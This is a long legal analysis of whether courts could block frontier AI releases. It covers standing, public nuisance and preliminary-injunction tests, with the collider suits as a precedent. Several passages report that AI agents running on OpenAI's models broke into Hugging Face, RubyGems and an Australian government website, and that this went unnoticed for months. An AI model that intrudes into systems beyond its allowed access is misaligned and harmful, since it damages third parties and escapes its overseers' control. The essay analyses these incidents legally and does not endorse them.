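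The court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. He relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. These are suggestive, but three cases are too few to support a confident forecast.

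### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion's case is about a much more sudden loss of access. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it on 12 June, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S*. It was responding to an order from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, that covered foreign nationals, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company cut off everyone else too because it could not reliably check nationality in real time (The Next Web (2026)).

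Legion sued on 23 June, asking the court to vacate the directive and signalling that it would also seek an injunction. Legion claimed in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model "integral to building and operating its platform", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A contract and a list of employees who have lost access are concrete evidence. The claim that the company's survival was at stake is harder to accept, since Fable 5 had been public for three days. A judge would want to know what Legion used before 9 June and why it could not go back to it.

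The June press reports were published before any ruling. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 with nationality checks, so the remaining harm was that people such as Legion's Canadian developers were still excluded. The government could then argue that the rest of the case was moot. Even if Legion had won completely, cancelling the directive would have allowed Anthropic to serve the Canadians without requiring it to.

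Legion also faced a legal obstacle that Anthropic did not. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the APA's provisions on judicial review, so a company cannot overturn such a decision merely by showing that the agency's reasons were poor. It can still claim that the agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, and MLex reports that Legion argued the directive exceeded the export-control statute. Claims that an agency exceeded its powers rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited them to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute.

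The exemption covers only that Act. If the Commerce Department also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, Legion could ask for ordinary APA review of that part of the decision. TikTok did this in 2020, and a judge in the same Washington court blocked the department's restrictions on the app. If the government later prohibits publishing a model's weights, the statute it uses could likewise determine whether a judge ever examines the evidence of danger.

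### Whom an order protects after *Trump v. CASA*

Until 2025, a federal judge who found a government policy unlawful would sometimes forbid the government to apply it to anyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to do this. An injunction may go no further than needed to give complete relief to the plaintiffs who have standing. People in the same position can still sue as a class, and the Court left open whether courts can vacate an agency action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

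That open question matters to users of a hosted model. Anthropic can give one customer access without giving it to another, so a judge could limit an injunction to Legion's employees. Other companies with foreign staff would then have to sue for themselves. If courts continue to understand vacatur as they do now, it would remove the directive for all of them.

*CASA* is much less of an obstacle to an order against publishing weights. The Court gave the example of someone who sues a neighbour over loud music. The only way to help the plaintiff is to have the music turned down, which also helps the other neighbours. Similarly, a judge cannot protect one plaintiff from a published model while everyone else downloads it. *CASA* also does not limit the Florida and California state judges hearing the suits against developers, because it concerns the powers of federal courts.

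### What carries over to suits against developers

Anthropic had advantages that a plaintiff suing a developer will lack. The APA applies only to federal agencies, and the constitutional rights Anthropic relied on protect people against the government, not private companies. Florida and the nonprofits therefore cannot use a constitutional violation to establish irreparable harm. They also cannot argue that the defendant is immune from damages, although they can argue that no developer could pay for a catastrophe.

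A plaintiff trying to stop a release would also have a different kind of harm to prove. Anthropic and Legion complained of losing access or business that a court could help to restore, and Anthropic could point to deals that had already collapsed. The plaintiff in a release case has to rely largely on forecasts of what strangers will do with the model. An injunction would also burden the developer more than Judge Lin's burdened the government. The developer could produce sales projections to show what a delay would cost, and would ask for far more than $100 in security.

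Judge Lin accepted that national security is a weighty interest but found no evidence that the bans would avert a specific risk. Plaintiffs who ask a judge to stop a model because it might help someone build a weapon should expect to be asked for the same kind of evidence. The D.C. Circuit was more willing to accept the Pentagon's assessment of danger, but a nonprofit can't expect the deference that judges give the government on national security.

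Another part of her reasoning could help Florida. Government lawyers told her they had no current plan to enforce Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, but they would not agree to an order forbidding enforcement. She took the refusal as a sign that the threat was still immediate. Florida could ask OpenAI to agree to an order making its voluntary training pause binding and, if the company declined, make the same argument.

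The California case moved quickly, which is encouraging for plaintiffs, but the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule. The hypothetical Oregon nonprofit filed its complaint 18 days before the release of the weights, so a ruling 17 days after filing would have come one day before the release. But if the judge had then suspended her injunction for seven days, as Judge Lin did, the developer could still have published the weights the next day.

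## Who can sue before any harm has happened?

A person who fears that next month's model will help someone build a weapon has not yet been harmed, unlike Anthropic and Legion. Federal courts dismiss most such suits without deciding whether the fear is reasonable, which makes state courts and state attorneys general more important.

### The federal test

The US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has derived the standing test from those words. A plaintiff must show three things:

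- Injury: the harm is concrete, affects the plaintiff personally, and has either happened or is imminent.
- Causation: the harm comes from the defendant's conduct and not from someone else's independent choice.
- Redressability: the order the plaintiff wants would probably prevent or repair the harm.

The imaginary Oregon nonprofit would struggle with all three. It would have to show that an attack using the weights is likely to hurt it or one of its members, that the developer is responsible for what a stranger does with the weights, and that blocking this release would prevent the attack.

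The Supreme Court has described in several ways how likely a future harm must be before someone can sue over it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared the government would use it to intercept their conversations with contacts abroad. The Court ruled against them 5–4 because the harm had to be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on a series of guesses: that the government would target those contacts, use this law to do it, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception and catch the plaintiffs' own messages. Some plaintiffs had paid for flights to avoid talking by phone, but the Court held that this didn't give them standing to sue, because otherwise anyone could get standing by spending money in response to a fear.

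A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court unanimously allowed an anti-abortion group to challenge an Ohio law against false campaign statements before anyone had prosecuted the group. A "substantial risk" of harm was enough. The threat was credible because the group planned to repeat statements that had already led to proceedings against it.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court treated injunctions and damages differently. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, but had sent only 1,853 of their credit reports to businesses. The other 6,332 people could not collect damages for the risk that somebody would see theirs. The Court added that a person can still seek an injunction to prevent harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

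The most recent of these cases, *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), is the least favourable to advocacy groups. Doctors who opposed abortion challenged looser rules on an abortion pill that they did not prescribe. The Court unanimously found their predicted injuries too speculative and held that an organisation does not gain standing by spending money to campaign against something. It also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue, because a question that nobody has standing to bring to court can be left to Congress and the voters.

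None of these cases gives a percentage, which matters a lot for catastrophes, where the probability may be low and the harm enormous. Some judges have weighed the two together. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, although the added lifetime risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 per person. The group had nearly half a million members, so the added risk could be expected to give two to four of them cancer. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court refused to infer from the size of a group's membership that some member would be harmed by logging. Mank (2011) discusses how *Summers* affected the pesticide ruling. He had earlier argued that the Court had rejected standing based on probability and that a "realistic threat" would be a better test.

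The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Hawaii, has asked plaintiffs to show a "credible threat" of harm. In a dispute over a federal reservoir, it let farmers sue over salty water before their crops died, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Central Delta Water Agency v. United States*. The farmers had planted the crops and could identify the water that would damage them. A person who fears an AI catastrophe usually can't be that specific.

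A related doctrine, ripeness, keeps courts out of disputes that depend on events that may never happen. If a developer has not decided whether to publish a model's weights, a judge may find a suit to block publication premature. An announced release date solves that problem, but a developer does not have to announce one. A plaintiff may therefore have only days to sue after the dispute becomes ripe and before the weights are published.

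### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

Federal courts have dealt with a claim that a technical project could destroy the world. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash particles together. They alleged that the collisions might create a microscopic black hole, convert the Earth into a "strangelet" of exotic matter, or start a runaway reaction through a particle called a magnetic monopole.

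CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, disputed how the plaintiffs had delivered the court papers and never took part in the case. The remaining defendants were the US agencies that had helped pay for the collider. The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an agency to study the environmental effects of a "major Federal action" before taking it.

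In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the federal district court in Hawaii dismissed a suit over the Large Hadron Collider because the American share of the project was too small to count as a "major federal action" under the National Environmental Policy Act. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. Gillmor did not decide whether the plaintiffs had standing or whether the collider was safe, although a government witness had submitted a CERN safety review that found no basis for concern. She wrote that Congress did not pass the Act to let scientists' disagreements proceed in federal court.

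The collider's first beam circulated on 10 September 2008, eight days after the hearing and 16 days before the ruling. Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that he had no standing. He had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", which did not amount to a credible threat. He also failed to show causation and redressability. CERN controlled the collider and was not before the court, so no order against the US agencies would have stopped it. The decision is short and is not binding precedent, but later judges can see how the panel handled the problem.

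A weaker US government argument, which Tan recounts on a Michigan law journal's website, was that Sancho had no personal injury because the collider could hurt him only by destroying the entire world. It would be strange if someone with standing to challenge a threat to his life lost it because the threat extended to everyone. The Supreme Court has said that a concrete harm can support standing even when many people share it. The appeals court did not adopt the government's argument, and Wagner lost because he could not show that the danger was credible or that the court could stop it.

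### Would a plaintiff who fears AI do better?

In the first substantial test of this question, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety, asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company had put comprehensive safety measures in place. The judge dismissed the complaint for lack of standing.

The judge italicized the verbs in Hunt's predictions: jobs "could" disappear, tourism "faces potential disruption", AI "may" misuse Hawaiian culture. She found that none of these harms was certainly impending or would affect Hunt differently from his neighbours, and that his expertise didn't give him a personal stake. She quoted a California judge who had told other plaintiffs worried about AI "that they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

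The judge used *Clapper*'s strict phrase and did not discuss the "substantial risk" alternative, though Hunt's allegations were so general that he would probably have lost under either. She also found that an order against OpenAI would do little while competitors offered similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt argued that the Supreme Court had let Massachusetts sue over greenhouse gases even though other polluters would remain, but the judge answered that Congress had expressly authorised that kind of challenge. She let him try again, and by October he had filed an amended complaint and a new request for an injunction, according to Mealey's' *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

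Judges have applied the same distinction between possible and actual harm to more ordinary AI disputes. Users of Google's Gemini sued in a California federal court, alleging that the company had switched it on by default and that it "could have" read their private messages. In July 2026 the judge found no concrete injury. Inside Class Actions, a legal blog, concludes that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool did rather than what it could do.

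The incidents of 2026 give plaintiffs much more to allege. Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and a company in that position has a concrete injury that would easily give it standing to sue for damages. To get an injunction, however, it must show that the harm is likely to happen to it again. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), in which a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could not get an order against chokeholds because he couldn't show that officers would probably choke him again. Repeated incidents make it likely that agents will break into some company's systems, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular company will be the target.

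Causation is easier to show for harm by runaway agents than for misuse of published weights. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own test, so the company can't blame an independent criminal. With published weights, someone has to download them, remove the safeguards and decide to hurt people, so a plaintiff would need evidence that such misuse is predictable. Federal standing is therefore harder to establish for open-weight releases, which courts can't reverse.

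The other developers are still a problem for redressability. A plaintiff can sue several of them together, as the San Francisco nonprofits did, but that won't help if a comparable model can already be downloaded elsewhere. The plaintiff would then have to show that the new model poses a danger that the published ones do not. But it could sue the company that controls the file, whereas Sancho and Wagner never got CERN into court.

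Together, the incidents strengthen a federal case against unsafe testing, especially for a company whose systems the agents have attacked more than once. They do little to help a member of the public who fears extinction. Her lawyer would still have to connect a break-in at a software company to her own death, and under *Clapper* each uncertain step in that chain weakens her claim to standing.

### Why plaintiffs go to state court

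The constitutional limit applies only to federal courts. Hunt argued that Hawaii's Supreme Court had accepted technical expertise and long involvement in an issue as grounds for standing, but the federal judge answered that the federal test was stricter. Hunt might have done better in state court. OpenAI could have removed the case to federal court, but a federal judge who found no standing would then have had to send it back to state court.

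California has no general requirement like the federal one, but its legislature and voters have put limits on particular claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which the nonprofits rely on, a judge can restrain anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unfair or unlawful business practice, even before the practice begins. Anyone could sue under it on behalf of the public until 2004, when voters restricted private suits to people who have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice.

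An advocacy group can meet that requirement by spending its own resources. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent about 200 hours or more responding to the policy. The California Supreme Court held that this staff time could count as lost money or property if the group was pursuing a genuine mission it already had, was responding to a threat to that mission, and spent the time independently of the costs of the lawsuit.

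The four nonprofits say they diverted money and staff in this way. Each will have to prove it with timesheets, budgets or similar records, and time spent preparing the complaint won't count. Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971, should have no trouble showing that its mission predates the dispute. If only one of the four succeeds, its claim can still go ahead.

The developers have a decent argument for asking California's courts to reconsider *Aetna*. California's statute also requires "injury in fact", a phrase the voters borrowed from federal law, and a year after *Aetna* the US Supreme Court held that a group cannot gain standing just by spending money. But a trial judge in San Francisco must follow *Aetna* until the state's highest court changes it.

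In California, as in most states, a private plaintiff who sues directly for public nuisance must also have suffered a special injury, one different in kind from the public's and not just worse. If a factory blocks a river, the ferry operator can sue, but someone who likes to swim there can't. Hugging Face could probably meet this test, but a person who only shares everyone's risk of a catastrophe could not.

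The Unfair Competition Law may offer a way around the special injury rule. In 1998 the California Supreme Court let a private group use that law against shops accused of selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute banning such sales gave private parties no right to sue. The nonprofits can argue that the law likewise lets them sue over a nuisance without proving a special injury. The defendants will presumably respond that this would make the special injury rule pointless.

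Attorneys general avoid most of the limits on suing before harm has happened. California's attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. The state's public officers can also sue to end a public nuisance without having suffered a special injury. Florida's consumer statute allows a suit against anyone who has violated it, is violating it, or is "likely to violate" it.

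Florida also alleges deception that has already happened. The Florida Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings when it announced the suit in June (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). If the state proves that, the court can find a violation without predicting future harm. But when the state asks for an order against future models, the court will still have to consider such predictions.

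The federal government might want to block such suits, but it also needs standing. On 30 April 2025 it sued Hawaii to prevent the state from suing fossil fuel companies, but Hawaii sued them the next day. A federal judge later dismissed the government's suit for good (*USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss*, 2026). The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General (2026) called the government's fears about the effects of the state's case hypothetical. An administration that tried to stop a state from suing an AI developer would probably face the same objection.

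### Is a future danger a public nuisance?

A plaintiff with standing also needs a legal claim, which means identifying a rule that the defendant has broken or is about to break. No general American law forbids building a dangerous AI model, so plaintiffs have turned to public nuisance. That doctrine is flexible enough to cover hazards that no legislature foresaw, though courts disagree about how flexible it is.

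*People v. ConAgra* (2017) is the most useful precedent for the California plaintiffs. Ten cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors decades earlier. A California appeals court upheld the companies' liability because they had encouraged this use while actually knowing it was dangerous. It also approved a fund for removing the hazard from homes built before 1951. The fund was meant to prevent further poisoning, not to compensate past victims, so the cities and counties did not have to wait until a child in each house fell ill.

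The developers' own warnings fit the knowledge requirement in *ConAgra* fairly well, but the rest of the comparison is weaker. In that case, the paint was already on the walls, and doctors knew what lead did to children. A model that nobody has trained or published is not yet a hazard in anyone's home, and experts disagree about what it would do. *ConAgra* supports acting against an existing danger before it causes another injury, but the nonprofits need more than that.

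Oklahoma's highest court read nuisance law much more narrowly in 2021, when it overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over the marketing of opioid painkillers. It held that the state's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. It reasoned in part that a manufacturer no longer controls its product after the sale and cannot clean up the harm. OpenAI argued similarly against Hunt that nuisance does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product (MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025)).

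Under the Oklahoma court's reasoning about control, a nuisance claim over an AI model would be weakest just after an open-weight release. The developer has complete control before the release, so a plaintiff could argue that nuisance law should apply then. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California or Florida, but defendants there will cite it.

Older cases allow judges to stop a nuisance before it causes injury. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned mine and remove the waste. Experts had testified that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape. The court found the danger highly probable and said it did not have to wait for the accident. The evidence was about one site, known chemicals and a physical process that engineers understood, and experts on AI catastrophe can't yet offer anything as precise.

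Lawyers are therefore cautious about these suits, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. The commentator Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the nonprofits have documented real problems of control but will find it much harder to justify the order they want, which would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems of 12 November 2026. He objects that the complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. Nobody can predict every behaviour of an aircraft or a drug, yet regulators allow both because people can test and monitor them.

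Matthew Platkin, the nonprofits' lawyer and a former attorney general of New Jersey, answers that the nuisance already exists. He argues that companies create it by knowingly developing and deploying systems that pose a catastrophic risk, and that the court should act before the harm becomes irreversible. He also calls it "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are unsafe in any respect (Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*). That is too broad, since companies lawfully sell knives, cars and medicines with known dangers. The aircraft comparison is also imperfect, because a regulator must approve a new airliner before it carries passengers, while frontier models need no equivalent approval.

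The Hindustan Times reports that the nonprofits' claim covers past incidents as well as future harm. A judge could separate the two. The intrusions that have already happened might support an order on how companies test and contain their agents. A freeze on all more capable models would also depend on the forecast of catastrophe, and that part of the claim looks likely to fail on present evidence.

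### When a statute lets citizens sue

Suing before any harm has happened is much easier when a legislature has written the rule, as a case against Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, shows. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over dozens of methane gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which help to power a data centre across the state line in Memphis. The group says the company is running them without the permits required by the federal Clean Air Act, which expressly lets private citizens sue over violations.

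Congress can't waive the constitutional test, so the NAACP still needs members with a real injury. Its members include families who live near the plant and breathe the air. The group says the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The residents have to prove that xAI needed a permit and had none, but not that a turbine gave anyone asthma. xAI can respond that Mississippi's regulators say portable turbines don't require a permit.

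In June the Justice Department asked the court to end the case, claiming that only the federal government could decide whether such a suit continued. The department also called AI a matter of national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October, finding that no plausible reading of the Act gave the government such a veto (IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*). She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request to shut the turbines down while the case proceeds.

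If the NAACP wins that request, xAI could lose some of the electricity it uses for its models, although the case is not about what those models might do. A plaintiff worried about the models themselves has no equivalent permit requirement to cite, so she has to persuade a judge that the release is dangerous. The families in Southaven, by contrast, can rely on Congress's decision to regulate the danger they face.

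## What must be proved to stop a release before trial?

Because a trial can take years and a developer can publish model weights in minutes, even a plaintiff with standing and a good legal claim has to persuade a judge to stop the release before trial, after a hearing or two and on incomplete evidence. A preliminary injunction is meant for this situation. According to *An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions* (2017), one of its purposes is to make sure the court's eventual decision still matters.

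### The federal test

Federal judges apply the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). Environmental groups had asked for limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, because the noise can injure whales and dolphins. The Court held that a plaintiff must show four things:

- It will probably win the case.
- It will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order.
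- The balance of hardship between the two sides favours it.
- The order is in the public interest.

Until then the Court had relied on general principles, and *A Mild Winter* (2013) describes this as its first endorsement of a four-part test.

A nonprofit seeking to stop a release must first show that publishing the weights would probably break a legal rule. Without this, it can fail even with excellent evidence that the model is dangerous. If the weights count as speech, the Constitution adds a stricter rule.

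On irreparable harm, the Ninth Circuit had accepted a "possibility" from plaintiffs with strong cases. The Supreme Court called that too lenient. It also criticised the trial judge for not asking how much harm would remain under four other restrictions, which the Navy had stopped contesting. A judge in a release case should similarly ask how much danger remains after the developer's own precautions, and how much danger this model adds beyond that of models anyone can already download.

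The environmental groups lost on the last two requirements. The Navy itself predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and 170,000 disturbances of their behaviour, but the Court held that the need to train against quiet submarines plainly outweighed even likely injury. It also said the lower courts should not have dismissed the Navy's forecasts of the injunction's effects as speculative, since such forecasts nearly always are. A developer could use that argument to defend its own predictions about the effects of delay, but it could not expect the deference that the Court gave to senior Navy officers.

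Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, wanted to keep a sliding scale, under which a plaintiff who is very likely to win can get an injunction with a lower probability of harm. The Ninth Circuit kept a different sliding scale in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), a case about logging in a burned Montana forest. It held that a plaintiff who raises "serious questions" about the law can get an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in its favour, but must still show that irreparable harm is likely. This test would help a plaintiff with a new kind of nuisance claim against an AI developer, because nobody yet knows whether the law covers it, but it would not help if the plaintiff's evidence of danger were weak.

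*eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) sets the test for an injunction after trial. MercExchange had proved that eBay infringed its patent on a method of selling goods online, and the appeals court treated an injunction as almost automatic. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and held that a winning plaintiff must show that its injury is irreparable, that money is an inadequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Proving that a release is unlawful therefore doesn't guarantee an order against it.

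### California and Florida

State courts use their own tests, and most of the suits to restrain developers are in state courts. Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI in October, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If these states ask for orders before trial, each judge could apply a different version of the test.

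California judges weigh two things together: the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side is likely to suffer before trial. A stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, although the plaintiff needs at least some possibility of winning. Because harm is part of this balance and not a separate requirement, a moderate chance of a grave injury may count for more than it would under *Winter*. California judges still refuse injunctions against purely speculative harm.

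Government plaintiffs have an extra advantage in California. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to stop a waste company from breaching its land-use permit. The California Supreme Court held that when a government is enforcing a law that expressly provides for injunctions and will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The judge then weighs the actual harms on both sides.

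California's attorney general can claim this presumption against OpenAI wherever the state relies on such a law, such as the Unfair Competition Law. The San Francisco nonprofits cannot, because they are private parties. OpenAI would probably try to rebut it by arguing that a long halt would let competitors overtake it. Large losses do not always prevent an injunction. In 2020, a California appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction that barred Uber and Lyft from treating their drivers as independent contractors.

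A private plaintiff in Florida must show that they are substantially likely to win, that they would suffer irreparable harm, that damages would not be an adequate remedy, and that an injunction would benefit the public. WPTV reports that Uthmeier says the state need not prove irreparable harm. He has some support from *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), in which a Florida appeals court held that judges presume irreparable harm when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power. The state would still have to show that training a model, as opposed to advertising one, probably violates a consumer statute.

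The same argument might have failed in federal court. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the ordinary *Winter* test to a federal labour agency, even though a statute let judges grant the agency any injunction they considered "just and proper". Last summer's dispute over removal to federal court was therefore partly about how much Florida has to prove.

### Comparing two mistakes

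A judge who rules before trial can go wrong by refusing an injunction to a plaintiff who deserves one or by granting it to a plaintiff who doesn't. In the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor, Judge Richard Posner reduced the choice to a formula. The judge should grant the injunction if

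P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Posner allowed judges to add harm to third parties on either side. In a release case, Hp would include harm to the victims of attacks that use the model, and Hd would include harm to the researchers and small companies who would have used the weights.

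Hp is the size of the possible loss multiplied by the probability that it happens, so the chance of a disaster is counted in Hp, not in P.

The numbers in this example are invented. A nonprofit has a 30% chance of winning a trial a year from now. Delaying release until then would cost the developer and would-be users $200 million they could never recover. If the model is hosted, criminals would use it to do an expected $100 million of irreparable harm before a court could order the company to switch it off. If the developer publishes the weights, the model can't be switched off, and there is a 1% chance that someone eventually uses it to cause $200 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $2 billion.

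| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hp | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Hd | $200 million | $200 million |
| P × Hp, with P at 30% | $30 million | $600 million |
| (1 − P) × Hd | $140 million | $140 million |
| Result | Refuse | Grant |
| Chance of winning that the plaintiff needs | Above 67% | Above 9% |

The legal case is equally strong in both columns, but the columns differ in how much a victory at trial would still help the plaintiff. Posner made the general point that the less the final remedy can do for the plaintiff, the stronger the argument for a preliminary one.

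No expert on AI misuse can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.2% chance, but the difference can change the ruling. At 0.2%, Hp would fall to $400 million and the left side to $120 million, and the judge should refuse.

Posner offered the formula as a short statement of the factors judges already consider, not as a new legal standard. Linda Mullenix still called it an "abomination in theory and practice" in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (1987) and objected to turning civil procedure into equations. The formula deserves much of that criticism as a way to calculate the answer in a release case, but it is more useful for finding the fact on which the answer depends.

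### When the possible loss is everything

The formula gives absurd results for the largest losses. Johnson (2009) wrote *The Black Hole Case*, about the attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, because no court had decided whether the fear was justified. He valued a year of human life at $129,000 and multiplied it by six billion people and the five billion years before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, to get $3.87 septillion, or 387 followed by 22 zeros.

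Even if the chance of losing that is one in a trillion and the plaintiff has a 1% chance of winning at trial, the left side of Posner's formula is about $39 billion. If delay would cost $200 million, the judge would have to grant the injunction. Anyone who could describe how a project might lead to extinction could therefore stop almost any project. If the loss is infinite, as some would say, the judge would have to grant the injunction at any probability above zero.

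Posner had tried a cost-benefit calculation for an earlier collider on Long Island. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and the chance of it at 1 in 10 million a year, and concluded that the experiment would lose society $100 million. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses. He valued a life at $35,000 instead of $50,000 and the yearly benefits at $350 million instead of $250 million, which turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have left out Posner's doubling of the total for future generations, but including it would still give a gain of about $950 million, so the omission doesn't undermine his criticism.

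Johnson would instead have judges examine the people who vouch for a project's safety. They can ask how new the underlying theory is, how likely ordinary mistakes are, whether the organisation discourages doubt, and who gains if the project goes ahead. The collider's history gave him some reason for concern. In 1999 physicists said that accelerators were too weak to make black holes, but in 2001 others showed that this collider might. The next assurance was that any black holes would evaporate, but a respected theorist questioned that too. Johnson also relies on the Oxford philosophers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, who observed that an expert's risk estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. A judge therefore has to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong.

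This approach may suit AI better than it suited physics, since the record is fuller and easier to understand. Florida says in its motion that it took five months for anyone, including OpenAI, to work out that the company's agents had attacked RubyGems, and that OpenAI did not learn of a June intrusion into an Australian government website until August. A judge can see why those delays matter without training in machine learning. They justify giving less weight to the company's assurances, though they are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Johnson himself thought a collider disaster unlikely, and he warned that if judges stopped every project they couldn't understand, frivolous objectors could halt any complicated science.

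### The price of requiring likely harm

*Winter* prevents the formula's absurd results because a court weighs the hardships only if the plaintiff first shows that harm is likely. Johnson had used the "serious questions" version of the test, under which a plaintiff who alleges that the world will end easily wins on hardship. That plaintiff would now lose for failing to show that the harm is likely.

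So would most plaintiffs who rely on forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Florida quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, on "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It also quotes a former OpenAI employee, now at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A judge who believed both would still lack evidence that the harm will probably happen, let alone before a trial.

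A serious drawback of the rule is that the size of a harm doesn't matter until its probability reaches a threshold that the Supreme Court hasn't specified. Read literally, the rule would deny an injunction to people who face a 10% chance of a deadly epidemic, even though a company that will probably lose its customers' goodwill can get one.

Economists have a reason to treat irreversible choices differently from reversible ones. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore. They showed that if better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

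Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring $500 million in benefits, with a 4% chance of $10 billion in harm. Publishing today is then worth $100 million on average. Suppose also that three months of testing would cost $50 million and reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer would publish in 96% of cases and hold back in the rest, which is worth $430 million on average. Waiting is therefore much better than publishing today, even though publishing today is better than never publishing. If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting wastes $50 million. A plaintiff who makes this argument should therefore tell the judge what the parties will learn during the delay. The argument is weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can learn while the service runs and shut it down if it proves dangerous.

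*Winter* has no obvious place for this reasoning, but some judges have been more flexible about likelihood when the harm would be permanent. In *Michigan v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011), five states asked for emergency measures, including closing locks near Chicago, to keep invasive carp out of Lake Michigan. They argued that an established population would be a public nuisance. The Seventh Circuit found a "non-trivial chance" of an invasion and accepted that the damage would be irreparable, but it refused the injunction, mainly because government agencies were already working hard to stop the fish and an order might get in their way. A plaintiff suing over weights could cite the court's treatment of harm and argue that no agency has comparable control over releases. The Fifth Circuit also gave weight to the permanence of the harm in *Defense Distributed*, a dispute over computer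 files for making guns.

A plaintiff could instead allege a smaller but more likely harm. It may be hard to prove that published weights will lead to an epidemic, but easier to prove that strangers will remove the safeguards and use the model to break into computers. The developer would answer that criminals already have other tools and that money can compensate the victims for much of their loss.

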